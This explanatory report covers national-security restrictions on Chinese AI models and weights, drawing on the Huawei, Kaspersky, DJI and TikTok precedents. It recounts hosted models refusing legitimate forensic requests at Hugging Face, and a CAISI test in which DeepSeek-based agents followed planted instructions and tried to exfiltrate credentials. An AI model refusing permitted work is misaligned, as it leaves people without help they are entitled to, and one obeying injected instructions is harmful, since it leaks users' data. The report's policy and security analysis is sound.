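# Restricting foreign AI models and weights on national security grounds

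## How foreign AI models reach users and what their developers can still control

Several governments restrict, or are considering restricting, artificial intelligence models from companies in rival states. The debate is mostly about Chinese models and took its present shape in January 2025, when China's DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones and that anyone could download. Italy's data protection authority banned DeepSeek's chatbot within 72 hours, as Christakis recounts in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, and governments from Washington to Canberra barred it from official devices. As of early December 2026, the United States has no general ban on Chinese models, but pressure for one is growing. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China compared these models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment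 that American phone carriers once bought because it was cheap and worked.

Italy's ban applied to a chatbot that DeepSeek runs on its own computers. An American company can also download DeepSeek's model and run it in Ohio, and a rule that makes sense for the chatbot may have no effect on the downloaded model.

### Weights, open models and agents

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that hold what the model learned in training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Developers choose how much access to give. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale from models nobody outside the company can use to models whose weights, data and code are all free to download. Many commercial models fall in between and are offered through an API (application programming interface), which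 lets software send requests to a model on someone else's servers and receive answers without the weights leaving those servers.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that calling such models "open source", as people often do, overstates how open they are. The developer usually keeps the training data private, and often much of the code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it.

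Developers cannot recall a model once they have published it. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can delete its copy, which will stop casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that anyone who has stored the file or uploaded it elsewhere still has it. Licence terms also give developers little control. Meta, the American company behind the Llama models, prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used Llama.

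Self-hosting means running downloaded weights on computers that the user or the user's supplier controls. A self-hoster can also train the model further (fine-tuning), compress it or merge it with another model, and the result is called a derivative model. Distillation produces a derivative less directly, by training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. This reproduces some of the teacher's behaviour without copying its weights. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or sending email, so its mistakes can take effect without a person acting on them.

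### Four routes to the user

Control over a foreign model divides differently depending on how the model arrives.

| Route | Who sees the user's data | Who can change the model after release | Who can switch it off | What the original training can still influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app or API | The developer, and any authority that can compel the developer | The developer, at any time | The developer; the user's government can try to block access | Everything the model writes or does; the developer can add filters on its servers |
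| A domestic cloud company hosting the weights | The cloud company and, where there is one, the business whose app uses it | The cloud company, which picks the version and can add its own filters | The cloud company, or a government with power over it | The model's answers and actions, including any slant, weakness or hidden behaviour |
| Self-hosting | The organisation running the model, unless an agent or other software sends data out | The organisation running it | The organisation running it | The same as with a cloud host, until someone retrains the model |
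| A derivative inside another company's product | The product's maker and its hosting supplier | The product's maker | The product's maker or its hosting supplier | Whatever survived the further training, which outsiders can rarely tell |

A developer can see what users type only when they use its own app or API. Under DeepSeek's privacy policy (2026), a company in Hangzhou controls users' personal data and collects, processes and stores it in China. The company may share the data with public authorities where it believes in good faith that this is necessary, and other firms in its group may use it to train models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, has similar terms in its *Kimi Privacy Policy* (2026). It collects conversations and uses de-identified text from them to improve its models unless a user asks customer service to stop. It may also process data without consent on grounds that include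 national security and instructions from government authorities.

An app with an American name also has to send its users' requests to DeepSeek's servers if it relies on DeepSeek's API. DeepSeek's policy does not cover people who use other firms' apps in this way, and DeepSeek leaves it to the app's maker to explain what happens to their data.

The developer of a hosted service can also suspend or change it without users having a say. When South Korea's privacy regulator objected to DeepSeek's data practices, the company suspended its service there, made changes and resumed within ten weeks, according to Christakis.

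Once a domestic cloud company hosts the weights, the model no longer has a connection to its developer. The weights are a file of numbers, so only the software running them can open an internet connection, and the cloud company controls that software. Even the House committees accept that running Chinese models on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The customer has to trust the cloud company instead of the developer. "Domestic" should probably refer to the cloud company's owner as well as the location of its data centre, since a parent company in China may be able to give its American subsidiary instructions.

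Self-hosting also removes the cloud company, so some organisations choose it for their most sensitive work. After AI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the hosted models that its staff first tried refused legitimate forensic requests. The staff then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own machines and kept the incident data in-house, according to *Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* by the security vendor F5. But self-hosters have to check whether a download can run unsafe code on their machines. According to Christakis, the security firm HiddenLayer found that R1's official configuration requires a setting that lets Python code from the download run on the user's machine. Another firm, Protect AI, found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 weights, but found altered third-party copies that could run arbitrary code as soon as someone loaded them.

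Where a model is hosted does not change what it learned in training. The best early evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2025 CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on local machines, so nothing it observed could have come from DeepSeek's servers. It then placed malicious instructions in text that AI agents would read. Agents built on the most robust DeepSeek model in the test followed the instructions and tried to send out users' login credentials in 37% of cases, against an average of 4% for the American models. The locally run model also gave answers that repeated the Chinese government's line on political topics.

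These results are more than a year old, and DeepSeek has since replaced the models tested. Any criminal can exploit a model's susceptibility to hijacking, and CAISI's figures are not evidence that DeepSeek introduced this weakness on purpose or could exploit it better than anyone else. But they do show that a model with access to tools can leak data from a machine its developer cannot reach, if an attacker feeds the model malicious instructions.

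Foreign models are hardest to identify when they reach users through derivatives. A person using a coding assistant or a customer service bot may not know which model it runs on, and the House Homeland Security Committee found much of this use hard to track. Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) describes cases including Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor. How much of the original model survives depends on how much the product's maker retrained it and on what data. Retraining can leave the original's flaws in place while weakening its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies that build on open weights inherit their flaws, and Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

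On all of these routes, the original developer also keeps influence over the next version. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, products built on the old ones would keep working but gradually fall behind. The venture capital firm invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in the question, but the reasoning holds regardless. Observers have predicted since January 2025 that Beijing would make Chinese companies stop. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) notes that the open releases had continued as of August 2026.

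### The main developers, and what counts as foreign

*Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China, profiles five Chinese companies that come up often in this debate. DeepSeek is known for mathematics and reasoning. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes Qwen, the model family with the most derivatives on Hugging Face. Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and MiniMax, which is listed in Hong Kong, makes models under its own name; both focus on coding and agents. Z.ai, which makes GLM, grew out of Tsinghua University. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department put Z.ai on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.

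It is easy to identify these companies as Chinese but harder to decide which models are Chinese, because at least five criteria are available: the developer's nationality, who owns the developer, where the model was trained, where it runs, and which earlier models it is derived from. The same file can count as Chinese under some of these criteria but not others.

Besides the full R1, DeepSeek released smaller models that it made by distilling R1's reasoning into models from two existing families, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3. If an American hospital runs one of the Llama-based versions on its own servers, the model is Chinese by developer and ownership but American by place of hosting. Its place of training is mixed, since Meta trained the base model and DeepSeek did the later training. Its ancestry is also mixed, because the starting weights are American and R1 is Chinese. A rule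 against models that descend from Chinese weights would not cover it. A rule that also counted distillation would, but it would also make some Chinese models partly American if the House committees are right that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

The right criterion depends on the concern. If the concern is that data will reach Beijing, what matters is where the model runs and who owns the host. Hidden behaviour depends on how the model was trained and the models it was derived from, so hosting it in the United States does little to address that risk. Ownership also matters because it affects what a government can make the company do.

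### What the National Intelligence Law requires

On this point, critics of Chinese technology cite the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) more often than any other statute. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require that help. Article 16 lets their officers, with the proper papers, enter restricted places, question people and examine files. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs them risks up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

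How far this reaches is disputed. The case for a narrow reading rests on limits in the text. Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law and respect the rights of individuals and organisations, and Article 27 allows people to report abuses. Under Article 11, agencies should collect information about foreign-linked conduct that endangers China's security, which seems closer to counter-espionage than to a general duty on companies to gather data about foreigners. The law also penalises obstruction but sets no penalty for merely failing to help.

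Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, reads China's National Intelligence Law much more broadly. He notes that the drafters never defined "intelligence" or "obstruct", so it is unclear when declining to help becomes obstruction. The law gives no explicit right to refuse and no procedure for suspending an improper demand. Article 2 ties intelligence to a concept of national security broad enough to include the economy and technology.

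The two sides even interpret the same edit to China's intelligence law in opposite ways. A May 2017 draft named "enterprises" among those with a duty to assist, but the final text has only "organisations". Tanner sees this as a softening, though one that may bring companies little practical relief. To Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief from the Swedish National China Centre, it looks like a deliberate choice to cover every type of organisation. She concludes that the law applies to foreign companies' operations inside China but not to their parent companies abroad, and that it does not stop a Chinese parent from instructing its overseas subsidiaries to cooperate. In an opinion Huawei submitted in 2018, a Chinese law firm took the opposite view about Huawei's own foreign subsidiaries.

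In Global Times' *China has never demanded enterprises collect data illegally* (2025), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responds that the government has never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally. This does not rule out the disputed case, a demand under Article 14, because such a demand would be legal in China.

The wording of China's intelligence law may matter less than both camps assume. Carlsson argues that the duty to help the security services long predates the law and rests on the power of the party-state, which companies could hardly defy whatever the law said. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* likewise describes the law as codifying existing practice. On that view, a narrow reading of the law offers foreign users little protection, and the law is poor evidence that any particular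 company has ever received a demand.

An agency could demand user conversations from DeepSeek, which has those of everyone who uses its app. Alibaba has no comparable data from firms that run Qwen on their own machines, so an agency would have to ask it for something else, such as a change to the weights before the next release. The law does not mention such requests, but its duty to "assist" is loose enough that the text does not rule them out.

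## What the bans on Huawei, Kaspersky and DJI rested on and achieved

The United States has used similar reasoning to restrict Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms equipment makers, then the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, and most recently DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the small drone market. Officials based their case mostly on what a foreign government could make each company do and what the company's products could access. They published little evidence that any of the companies had spied for its government. The House committees see Chinese AI models as the next case, which makes the cost and effectiveness of the earlier bans relevant.

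### Huawei and ZTE

In October 2012 the House Intelligence Committee advised American companies not to use equipment from Huawei or ZTE, after an 11-month investigation into Chinese telecoms companies' links with the state. Huawei complained that the committee had given no clear evidence for its concerns, according to Out-Law's *Chinese telecoms firms pose national security risk, US intelligence committee claims*. Judging by the public text, Huawei had a point, because the committee relied heavily on the two companies' failure to answer questions about their ties to Beijing. The committee put further material in a classified annex, so outsiders could not judge the full case. The 2026 report on AI models by the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee also has a classified annex. ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American technology to Iran, which is a reason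 to doubt its honesty but is not evidence that its equipment was a security risk.

The committee's advice was not binding, and small rural carriers kept buying the companies' equipment. Binding rules came years later, through several measures. Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 barred federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment, and later from contracting with companies that relied on it. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, to keep a "Covered List" of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. Carriers cannot spend federal subsidies on listed equipment. Since late 2022 the FCC has also refused to authorise new Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which in practice keeps it off the American market.

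The same law created a fund to help carriers remove equipment they already had, a programme known as "rip and replace". The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) shows that removal has been slow. The agency approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, but Congress at first provided only $1.9 billion and did not let the FCC borrow the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024. By June 2026, more than thirteen years after the committee's warning, smaller carriers had certified that the old equipment was gone in 53 of their 126 projects. Most of the other projects had extensions past the May deadline. Level 3, a larger carrier, has received funding for only about 30% of its approved costs and has until May 2027 to finish.

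Thirteen projects had been finished as of December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The jump since then, within a year or so of full funding, suggests that a lack of money caused much of the earlier delay, though the approaching deadline must also have sped up the work. The remaining obstacles are mostly physical. In the latest round of status updates, about 35% of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, 15% a shortage of workers, 15% bad weather and 11% problems with permits or site access.

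The final bill is not yet settled, since the FCC had approved only about $1.5 billion in claims by the end of May 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026) reports that the agency has already repaid the $3.08 billion loan with proceeds from a spectrum auction that drew $3.572 billion in winning bids. Auction revenue is also public money, so the repayment only moved the cost within the federal budget.

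The security benefit is harder to measure. The FCC counts finished projects, processing times and improper payments, and none of these measures whether American networks have become harder to spy on. In late 2024 American officials disclosed that a Chinese hacking group, Salt Typhoon, had broken into at least nine telecoms companies. The hackers relied heavily on known flaws in routers and other devices from American makers such as Cisco, and did not need Huawei equipment. Huawei equipment in the same networks might have given them an easier way in, so the breach does not show that removing it was pointless. But removing one supplier's equipment still leaves a state with capable hackers other ways in.

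### What British inspectors found in Huawei's code

Britain tried inspecting Huawei's products before banning them. In 2010 Huawei and the British government agreed to open a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine the company's products before and during their use in British networks. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. A board chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, oversaw the work, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year that the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters, and had no major concerns for 2019.

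The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* covers 2019, the last full year before Britain changed its policy. The centre, which had about 39 staff, evaluated 42 products that year and found many serious but basic vulnerabilities, such as default passwords, weak cryptography and memory errors that an attacker could exploit over the network. Flaws in equipment for fixed-line networks were so serious that British operators had to take emergency measures. Huawei fixed these flaws but introduced another major one in the process. The company had promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but a product that had already been through this programme still had significant vulnerabilities.

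The NCSC blamed these defects on poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. It said that a range of attackers could exploit them, but knew of no case in which anyone had done so in Britain.

Both sides of the argument could use the British inspectors' findings. The law firm Skadden, in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), interpreted the previous year's inspection results as strengthening American officials' concerns, but noted that the inspectors did not blame the Chinese state. That interpretation has some merit, because an intelligence agency doesn't need to plant a backdoor in a product that already has many security flaws. But a Russian agency or a criminal gang could use the same flaws, so the findings are a good argument against buying badly made equipment from anyone and a weaker one against buying Chinese equipment in particular.

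The maker of a flawed product may have one advantage over other attackers because it can learn of a flaw first. The British centre normally reported each flaw to Huawei's headquarters, the NCSC and the affected operators at the same time. If a flaw mattered nationally, the centre could withhold the details from Huawei until Britain had protected itself, as it did in 2019.

The inspectors also struggled to confirm that they had inspected the right code. They read source code, which engineers write, but networks run a compiled version that machines can execute and people can barely read. The inspectors therefore had to show that the source code produced the compiled version, a match they called binary equivalence. They managed this for eight product builds, each as a separate project. Huawei also supplied five different versions of its 5G base station to four British operators, so the inspectors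 had to repeat much of their work. The board could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. The NCSC still considered inspection, combined with careful network design, the best way to handle Huawei, and took the discovery of so many flaws as a sign that the system was working.

A few months later, in July 2020, the British government gave up on it and told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove what they had from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Ministers expected this to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. Their stated reason was that in May 2020 the United States had cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, and the NCSC no longer thought it could vouch for products built with substitutes. They did not claim to have caught Huawei spying. The United States and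 the governing party's own MPs had also put heavy pressure on ministers, so the technical reason was probably not the only one.

American sanctions had already been making inspection harder. The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and the listing came to cover the Banbury centre because Huawei's British subsidiary owned it. This delayed some of the inspectors' testing tools. Huawei also began replacing American parts, so the inspectors had to spend more effort on hardware. The listing probably also restricted Huawei's access to support for an ageing operating system in equipment that British operators were still using. By the end of 2019 the operators had updated or replaced only 17% of the affected circuit boards. A measure meant to protect the United States therefore left an ally with less secure equipment and made inspection a weaker alternative to a ban.

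### Kaspersky

The case against Kaspersky was largely about the access that antivirus software needs. An antivirus program has to inspect nearly every file on a computer and be able to block or delete what it finds, and its maker constantly sends it updates. This makes it useful to a spy.

In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered most federal agencies to start removing Kaspersky's products within 90 days. *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (Tatel, 2018), the appeals court ruling that later upheld Congress's ban, recounts the reasons given to Congress. Jeanette Manfra, a department official, testified that some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, that Russian law allowed the intelligence agencies to demand the company's help and to intercept traffic on Russian networks, and that all antivirus software has broad access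 to the machines it protects. An expert witness added that Russia might get into federal computers through Kaspersky without the company's willing help. When Senator Marco Rubio asked six heads of American intelligence agencies whether they would install the software on their own computers, all said no.

None of that is evidence of a breach. In its complaint, Kaspersky Lab (2018) pointed out that department officials had told Congress they had no conclusive evidence that the company had ever facilitated a breach of government systems. The closest thing to a public case came in October 2017, when American newspapers, citing unnamed officials, reported that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky's software to find secret files on the home computer of someone who worked for the National Security Agency. Kaspersky said that it had deleted the files it collected and given them to nobody, but confirmed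 that its antivirus program had copied secret American hacking tools from a home computer to the company in Moscow during a routine scan.

Congress followed the order with a law that banned all federal use of Kaspersky's hardware, software and services from October 2018. Kaspersky sued, arguing that the ban was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids. The main test is whether the burden on the company reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment. Judge David Tatel, writing for the court, found that it did. The court reasoned that there was a "not insignificant probability" that the products could have compromised federal systems and that the harm could have been great, so Congress did not have to wait until it could prove damage.

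Kaspersky had proposed milder measures, including an expiry date for the ban, a rule that let it keep federal customers if it left Russia, and the normal procedure for excluding a contractor. Tatel answered that the normal procedure would stop only new contracts, so software that agencies had already bought would stay on their machines. Kaspersky also complained that Congress had singled it out from the many companies with business in Russia. The court replied that Congress could deal with the most urgent threat first.

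The ruling is good authority for a government that wants to stop using a product on reasonable suspicion, but much weaker support for banning everyone else from using it. The court stressed that private customers could still buy from Kaspersky, and counted this in the law's favour. It also dismissed the case at an early stage, without deciding whether Kaspersky had ever helped the Russian government.

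In June 2024 the Commerce Department went further and banned Kaspersky's products outright. It was the first such ban under the department's information and communications technology and services (ICTS) rules, which let it prohibit transactions that involve technology from foreign adversaries. Kaspersky could make no new sales of its antivirus software in the United States from July and could send no updates from the end of September. The department did not penalise people who kept using the software, and had little need to, because antivirus software soon loses most of its value without updates on new threats.

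Kaspersky closed its American business. In September 2024 its software removed itself from many customers' computers and installed a different product, UltraAV, which surprised some of them. This saved customers the work of switching, but it also showed the kind of power over their machines that had worried officials for seven years.

### DJI

Critics of DJI fear that its drones could send pictures and location data from bridges, power lines and military sites to China, or that the company could send the drones a harmful update. DJI denies giving the Chinese government such data and says users decide what to share. As with Huawei, the US government restricted its own purchases first. The defence act for 2020 barred the military from buying Chinese drones, and the American Security Drone Act of 2023 extended the limits to other federal agencies.

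Everyone else kept buying DJI's cheap drones, and the House Homeland Security Committee lists police departments, farmers, builders, surveyors and the operators of power grids, water systems and pipelines among those who came to rely on them. In December 2024 Congress ordered a security review of the company and provided that DJI would go on the FCC's Covered List automatically if no agency completed the review within a year. When the year was up, the FCC listed new models of drones and their main components made in any foreign country. The government had judged foreign drones as a class and never published a detailed finding about DJI's.

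This restriction is milder than it sounds, because owners can keep flying the drones they have and shops can keep selling models that the FCC had already approved. The government has not set up a fund like the one for rural phone carriers, so police forces and farmers will pay for replacements themselves as their drones wear out, and American drones generally cost more. The measure stops dependence on new foreign models from growing and leaves existing dependence to shrink on its own, but after one year it is too early to judge the effect on security.

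The committees believe the warnings about Huawei and DJI came early and the response came far too late. The Huawei case supports this, because every year that rural carriers kept buying its equipment added to what the government would later pay to remove it. The Kaspersky case, which the chairmen leave out of their foreword, fits less well, because the cost of a delay depends on how hard the product is to remove. Kaspersky's customers switched within weeks, even though seven years had passed between the first federal order and the ban on sales.

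### A radio, an antivirus program, a drone and a file of weights

Weights differ from all these products in ways that affect the risk they pose and the cost of removing them. The table assumes that the user or a domestic cloud company runs the model.

| | Mobile network radio | Antivirus program | Drone | File of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged access | Carries customers' calls and data | Reads almost every file and can delete or install software | Records images and locations where it flies | None alone; an agent has whatever access its user gives it |
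| Remote updates | The maker supplies patches and the carrier installs them | Frequent and automatic | The maker supplies them, usually through its app | None; the user decides whether to download a new version |
| Traceability | The carrier knows where each one stands | Ordinary IT tools can find it | The owner can see it | The original file is easy to recognise, a renamed derivative often is not |
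| Replaceability | Months or years of work on towers | Days or weeks | The price of a new drone, plus training and new software | From almost no time to several months |

The Huawei comparison is most useful for showing how dependence builds up. Companies choose Chinese models for the same reasons rural carriers chose Chinese radios, and each makes a sensible decision for itself without considering what happens if everyone does the same. IANS reports that DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families and spent at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each. It had no contract with any of the developers and had paid them nothing, so the models would not appear in the kind of sales records a government might use to trace imported radios.

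Weights are harder to trace than anything in the earlier cases, as the committees acknowledge. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a base model from Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only because an independent developer worked it out. Carriers that applied to the removal programme could list their Huawei equipment, and the FCC can send inspectors to check that it has been removed. In May 2026 the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty against Stealth Communications for keeping inspectors out of two sites. An inspector who visits a software company cannot tell by looking whether someone has kept a copy of the weights.

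The Kaspersky case is a much closer match for DeepSeek's own app and API than for downloaded weights. Officials objected to Kaspersky because its software could read everything on a machine and the company, based in Moscow, could change that software overnight. An agent built on downloaded weights may also have wide access to a company's systems, and hidden behaviour from training could in principle misuse that access, but the developer cannot send it new instructions the way Kaspersky could send an update.

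The method that worked against Kaspersky would achieve little against models that people have already downloaded. Banning updates soon made the antivirus program useless, but a downloaded language model keeps working without them, so a rule that binds only the Chinese developer would leave existing copies running. To stop their use, the government would have to restrict the American companies that use or host the models. It placed no such restriction on the private customers of Kaspersky or DJI.

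The committees' prediction about cost also looks too confident. Smalley reports their warning that removing Chinese models once they are established would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. But replacing a model doesn't require work on cell towers, which weather can delay, and the best evidence from the committees' own investigation suggests a smaller task. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses.

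DoorDash may be able to replace a model more easily than many other organisations, because it has many engineers and knows which models it runs. A hospital whose supplier had built a product on someone else's derivative of a Chinese model might first have to find out that it had such a model at all. It would then depend on the supplier to replace the model and retest the product. If thousands of organisations were in that position, the total cost could be large, but neither the committees' Huawei figures nor DoorDash's estimate is a good guide to the amount. The cost would also depend on whether a comparable model from elsewhere was available, and the chairmen say that American developers have yet to match the Chinese combination of price, performance and flexibility.

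British experience with Huawei suggests that model weights are easier than network code to match to a tested copy, but harder to inspect. The Banbury inspectors struggled to show that the code they had read was the code in the network. Anyone with a weights file can compute a short digital fingerprint to confirm that it is identical to the one a laboratory tested, and researchers all over the world can test the same file. But the inspectors could read Huawei's source code and see that a password was missing or a check was wrong. Testers cannot read the numbers in a weights file that way, so they mostly have to run the model and watch what it does.

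## What investment reviews and the TikTok case show about ownership and control

A government that distrusts a product's foreign owner can ban the product, as the United States did with Kaspersky software, or leave it on the market and change who controls it. American officials have mostly tried to change control through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, chaired by the Treasury, that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. Its longest dispute was over TikTok, which is the closest precedent for what officials might demand of a Chinese company that runs an AI app for Americans.

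### How CFIUS judges a deal

CFIUS analyzes threat, vulnerability and consequence. It defines threat as the foreign buyer's intent and capability to harm national security, vulnerability as how far the nature of the American business exposes the country to harm, and consequence as the damage that could reasonably follow if the buyer exploited that vulnerability. A buyer with close ties to a hostile army is a serious threat, but it would find little to exploit in a chain of bakeries and much more in a company that holds soldiers' medical records.

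The committee needs credible evidence of the risk, but doesn't have to show that the buyer has done anything wrong. It must also find that other laws, apart from emergency economic powers, do not adequately protect the country. It can then approve the deal, set conditions, or suspend the deal and refer it to the President. Only the President can block a deal or, if it has closed, order the buyer to sell. The President also needs credible evidence of a threat to national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*. Companies usually withdraw or agree to sell once they see that the committee is likely to oppose the deal, rather than wait for a presidential order.

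Conditions can place extensive controls on how a company runs. A CFIUS risk matrix gives examples including source code reviews, limits on who can access data, outside monitors, audits, government inspections and a duty to give notice before changing supply. Officials must be able to verify that the company is complying, and TikTok's proposal later failed largely because it did not meet this requirement.

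### Grindr and Ralls

Kunlun, a Beijing gaming company, bought a stake in the gay dating app Grindr for $93 million in 2016 and took full ownership in 2018 (Morris, 2019, *After Being Declared a National Security Risk, Grindr Must Find New Owners*). It apparently did not ask CFIUS to clear either purchase. Reuters found that engineers in Beijing then had access for several months to data that included private messages and users' HIV status, but found no sign that anyone had misused it, according to Digital Trends. CFIUS gave no public reasons for objecting to Kunlun's ownership. The law firm Clifford Chance (2019) cited reports that officials feared the Chinese government could demand the data and use it to blackmail Americans.

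In May 2019 Kunlun agreed to sell Grindr by June 2020 or hand it to a trustee. In the meantime, Kunlun could not see sensitive user data or send it to China, and CFIUS appointed three directors to Grindr's board, according to KrASIA's *Grindr's Chinese owner reaches a deal with the US government*. CFIUS later approved a $620 million sale to the investor group San Vicente Acquisition, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's Kunlun says US approves sale of Grindr to investor group*.

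The sale may not have separated Grindr from Kunlun as fully as officials wanted. Reuters (2020) found that the buyers had financial and personal links to Kunlun, and that a close business associate of Kunlun's founder had tried to raise money for a fund to buy Grindr. The sale also could not retrieve any copies of users' data that someone in Beijing might already have made. A new owner would not necessarily treat the data better either, since Grindr had also drawn criticism for sharing users' HIV status without their permission.

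Owners have some legal protection against forced sales. In 2012 Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near a Navy training area, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. A federal appeals court found that the order deprived Ralls of its property without due process, as Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments, et al* (2014) summarises. The government should have notified Ralls, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond, according to *Landmark CFIUS Ruling in Ralls Case* (2014), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The court did not decide whether the wind farms were dangerous, and Ralls later settled.

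Ralls won because it owned property in the United States. A Chinese laboratory that only publishes weights may own nothing there, so it probably could not use this ruling to demand the evidence behind a restriction.

### TikTok, from Musical.ly to the 2024 law

CFIUS had authority over TikTok only because TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, had bought Musical.ly in 2017. Musical.ly was a Shanghai video app with an American business and a large following among American teenagers, and ByteDance merged it into TikTok the next year. The companies had not asked CFIUS to clear the purchase, and CFIUS opened a review in 2019.

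President Trump issued two orders against ByteDance in August 2020, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). The first used emergency economic powers to prohibit transactions with the company, but federal courts found that the prohibitions exceeded those powers and blocked them before they took effect. The second, issued days later, required ByteDance to give up everything that supported TikTok's American operations, along with the app's American user data. ByteDance challenged this order too, and in February 2021 a federal court paused the case so that the Biden administration could seek a solution short of a sale.

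ByteDance proposed to put American users' data in a separate American subsidiary whose directors the US government would approve. The American cloud company Oracle would store the data and inspect the app's source code, and the government could shut TikTok down if ByteDance broke the terms. ByteDance said it had spent more than $2 billion on the plan.

Officials rejected ByteDance's proposal because some data would still reach China, engineers there would still write much of the code, and nobody could check all of it. The government put the code at about two billion lines, which Oracle expected to need three years to review. ByteDance had also declined to stop sending American data to China to train its recommendation algorithm, according to the government's account in the U.S. Supreme Court ruling. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a separate opinion, doubted that criminal penalties for TikTok's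 American staff would deter Chinese agents.

Congress then passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024. The act made it unlawful for companies in the United States to distribute, maintain or update TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. This put the burden of compliance on app stores and hosting companies, which American courts can easily reach. A sale would count only if the President determined that it would end Chinese control and prevent any continuing operational relationship, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data. The President can also apply the law to other apps controlled by a foreign adversary if the apps let people create and share content and their operator has more than a million monthly users.

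### What the Supreme Court relied on

The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, with no dissents. The justices relied on the amount of sensitive data that TikTok collected from 170 million Americans and on China's legal power to demand it from ByteDance. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to gather intelligence. The justices held that Congress could act on a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, even if China had not yet used TikTok in this way. They decided the case on the public record, without considering the classified evidence that the government had filed.

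The government also argued that China could secretly manipulate what Americans saw on TikTok. The appeals court accepted this argument, but the U.S. Supreme Court did not rely on it, finding that Congress would have passed the law because of data collection alone. Justice Gorsuch welcomed this, because journalists and publishers also make content choices they do not fully disclose. The justices stressed that their ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

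The ruling therefore strengthens the case for restricting DeepSeek's own app, which also collects what people type and stores it in China, though that case would still depend on how many Americans use the app and what they disclose. The ruling gives much less support to restricting the same model when it runs in Ohio and DeepSeek receives no data. A complaint about the model's political slant would resemble the argument the justices left undecided, and free-speech law might limit a ban on the weights themselves.

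### The ownership settlement

TikTok briefly went offline in the United States after the ruling, then returned (Wiggin and Dana, *Supreme Court Update*, 2025). Trump took office the next day and postponed enforcement several times, although the law allowed only one extension of up to 90 days, and only with evidence of progress towards a sale.

The deal closed in January 2026. A new American joint venture took charge of American users' data, content moderation and the recommendation algorithm. It was to retrain the algorithm on that data in Oracle's cloud. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15%, and other investors took smaller stakes. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law considers a company foreign-controlled. ByteDance also kept the advertising and shopping businesses and licensed its algorithm to the venture.

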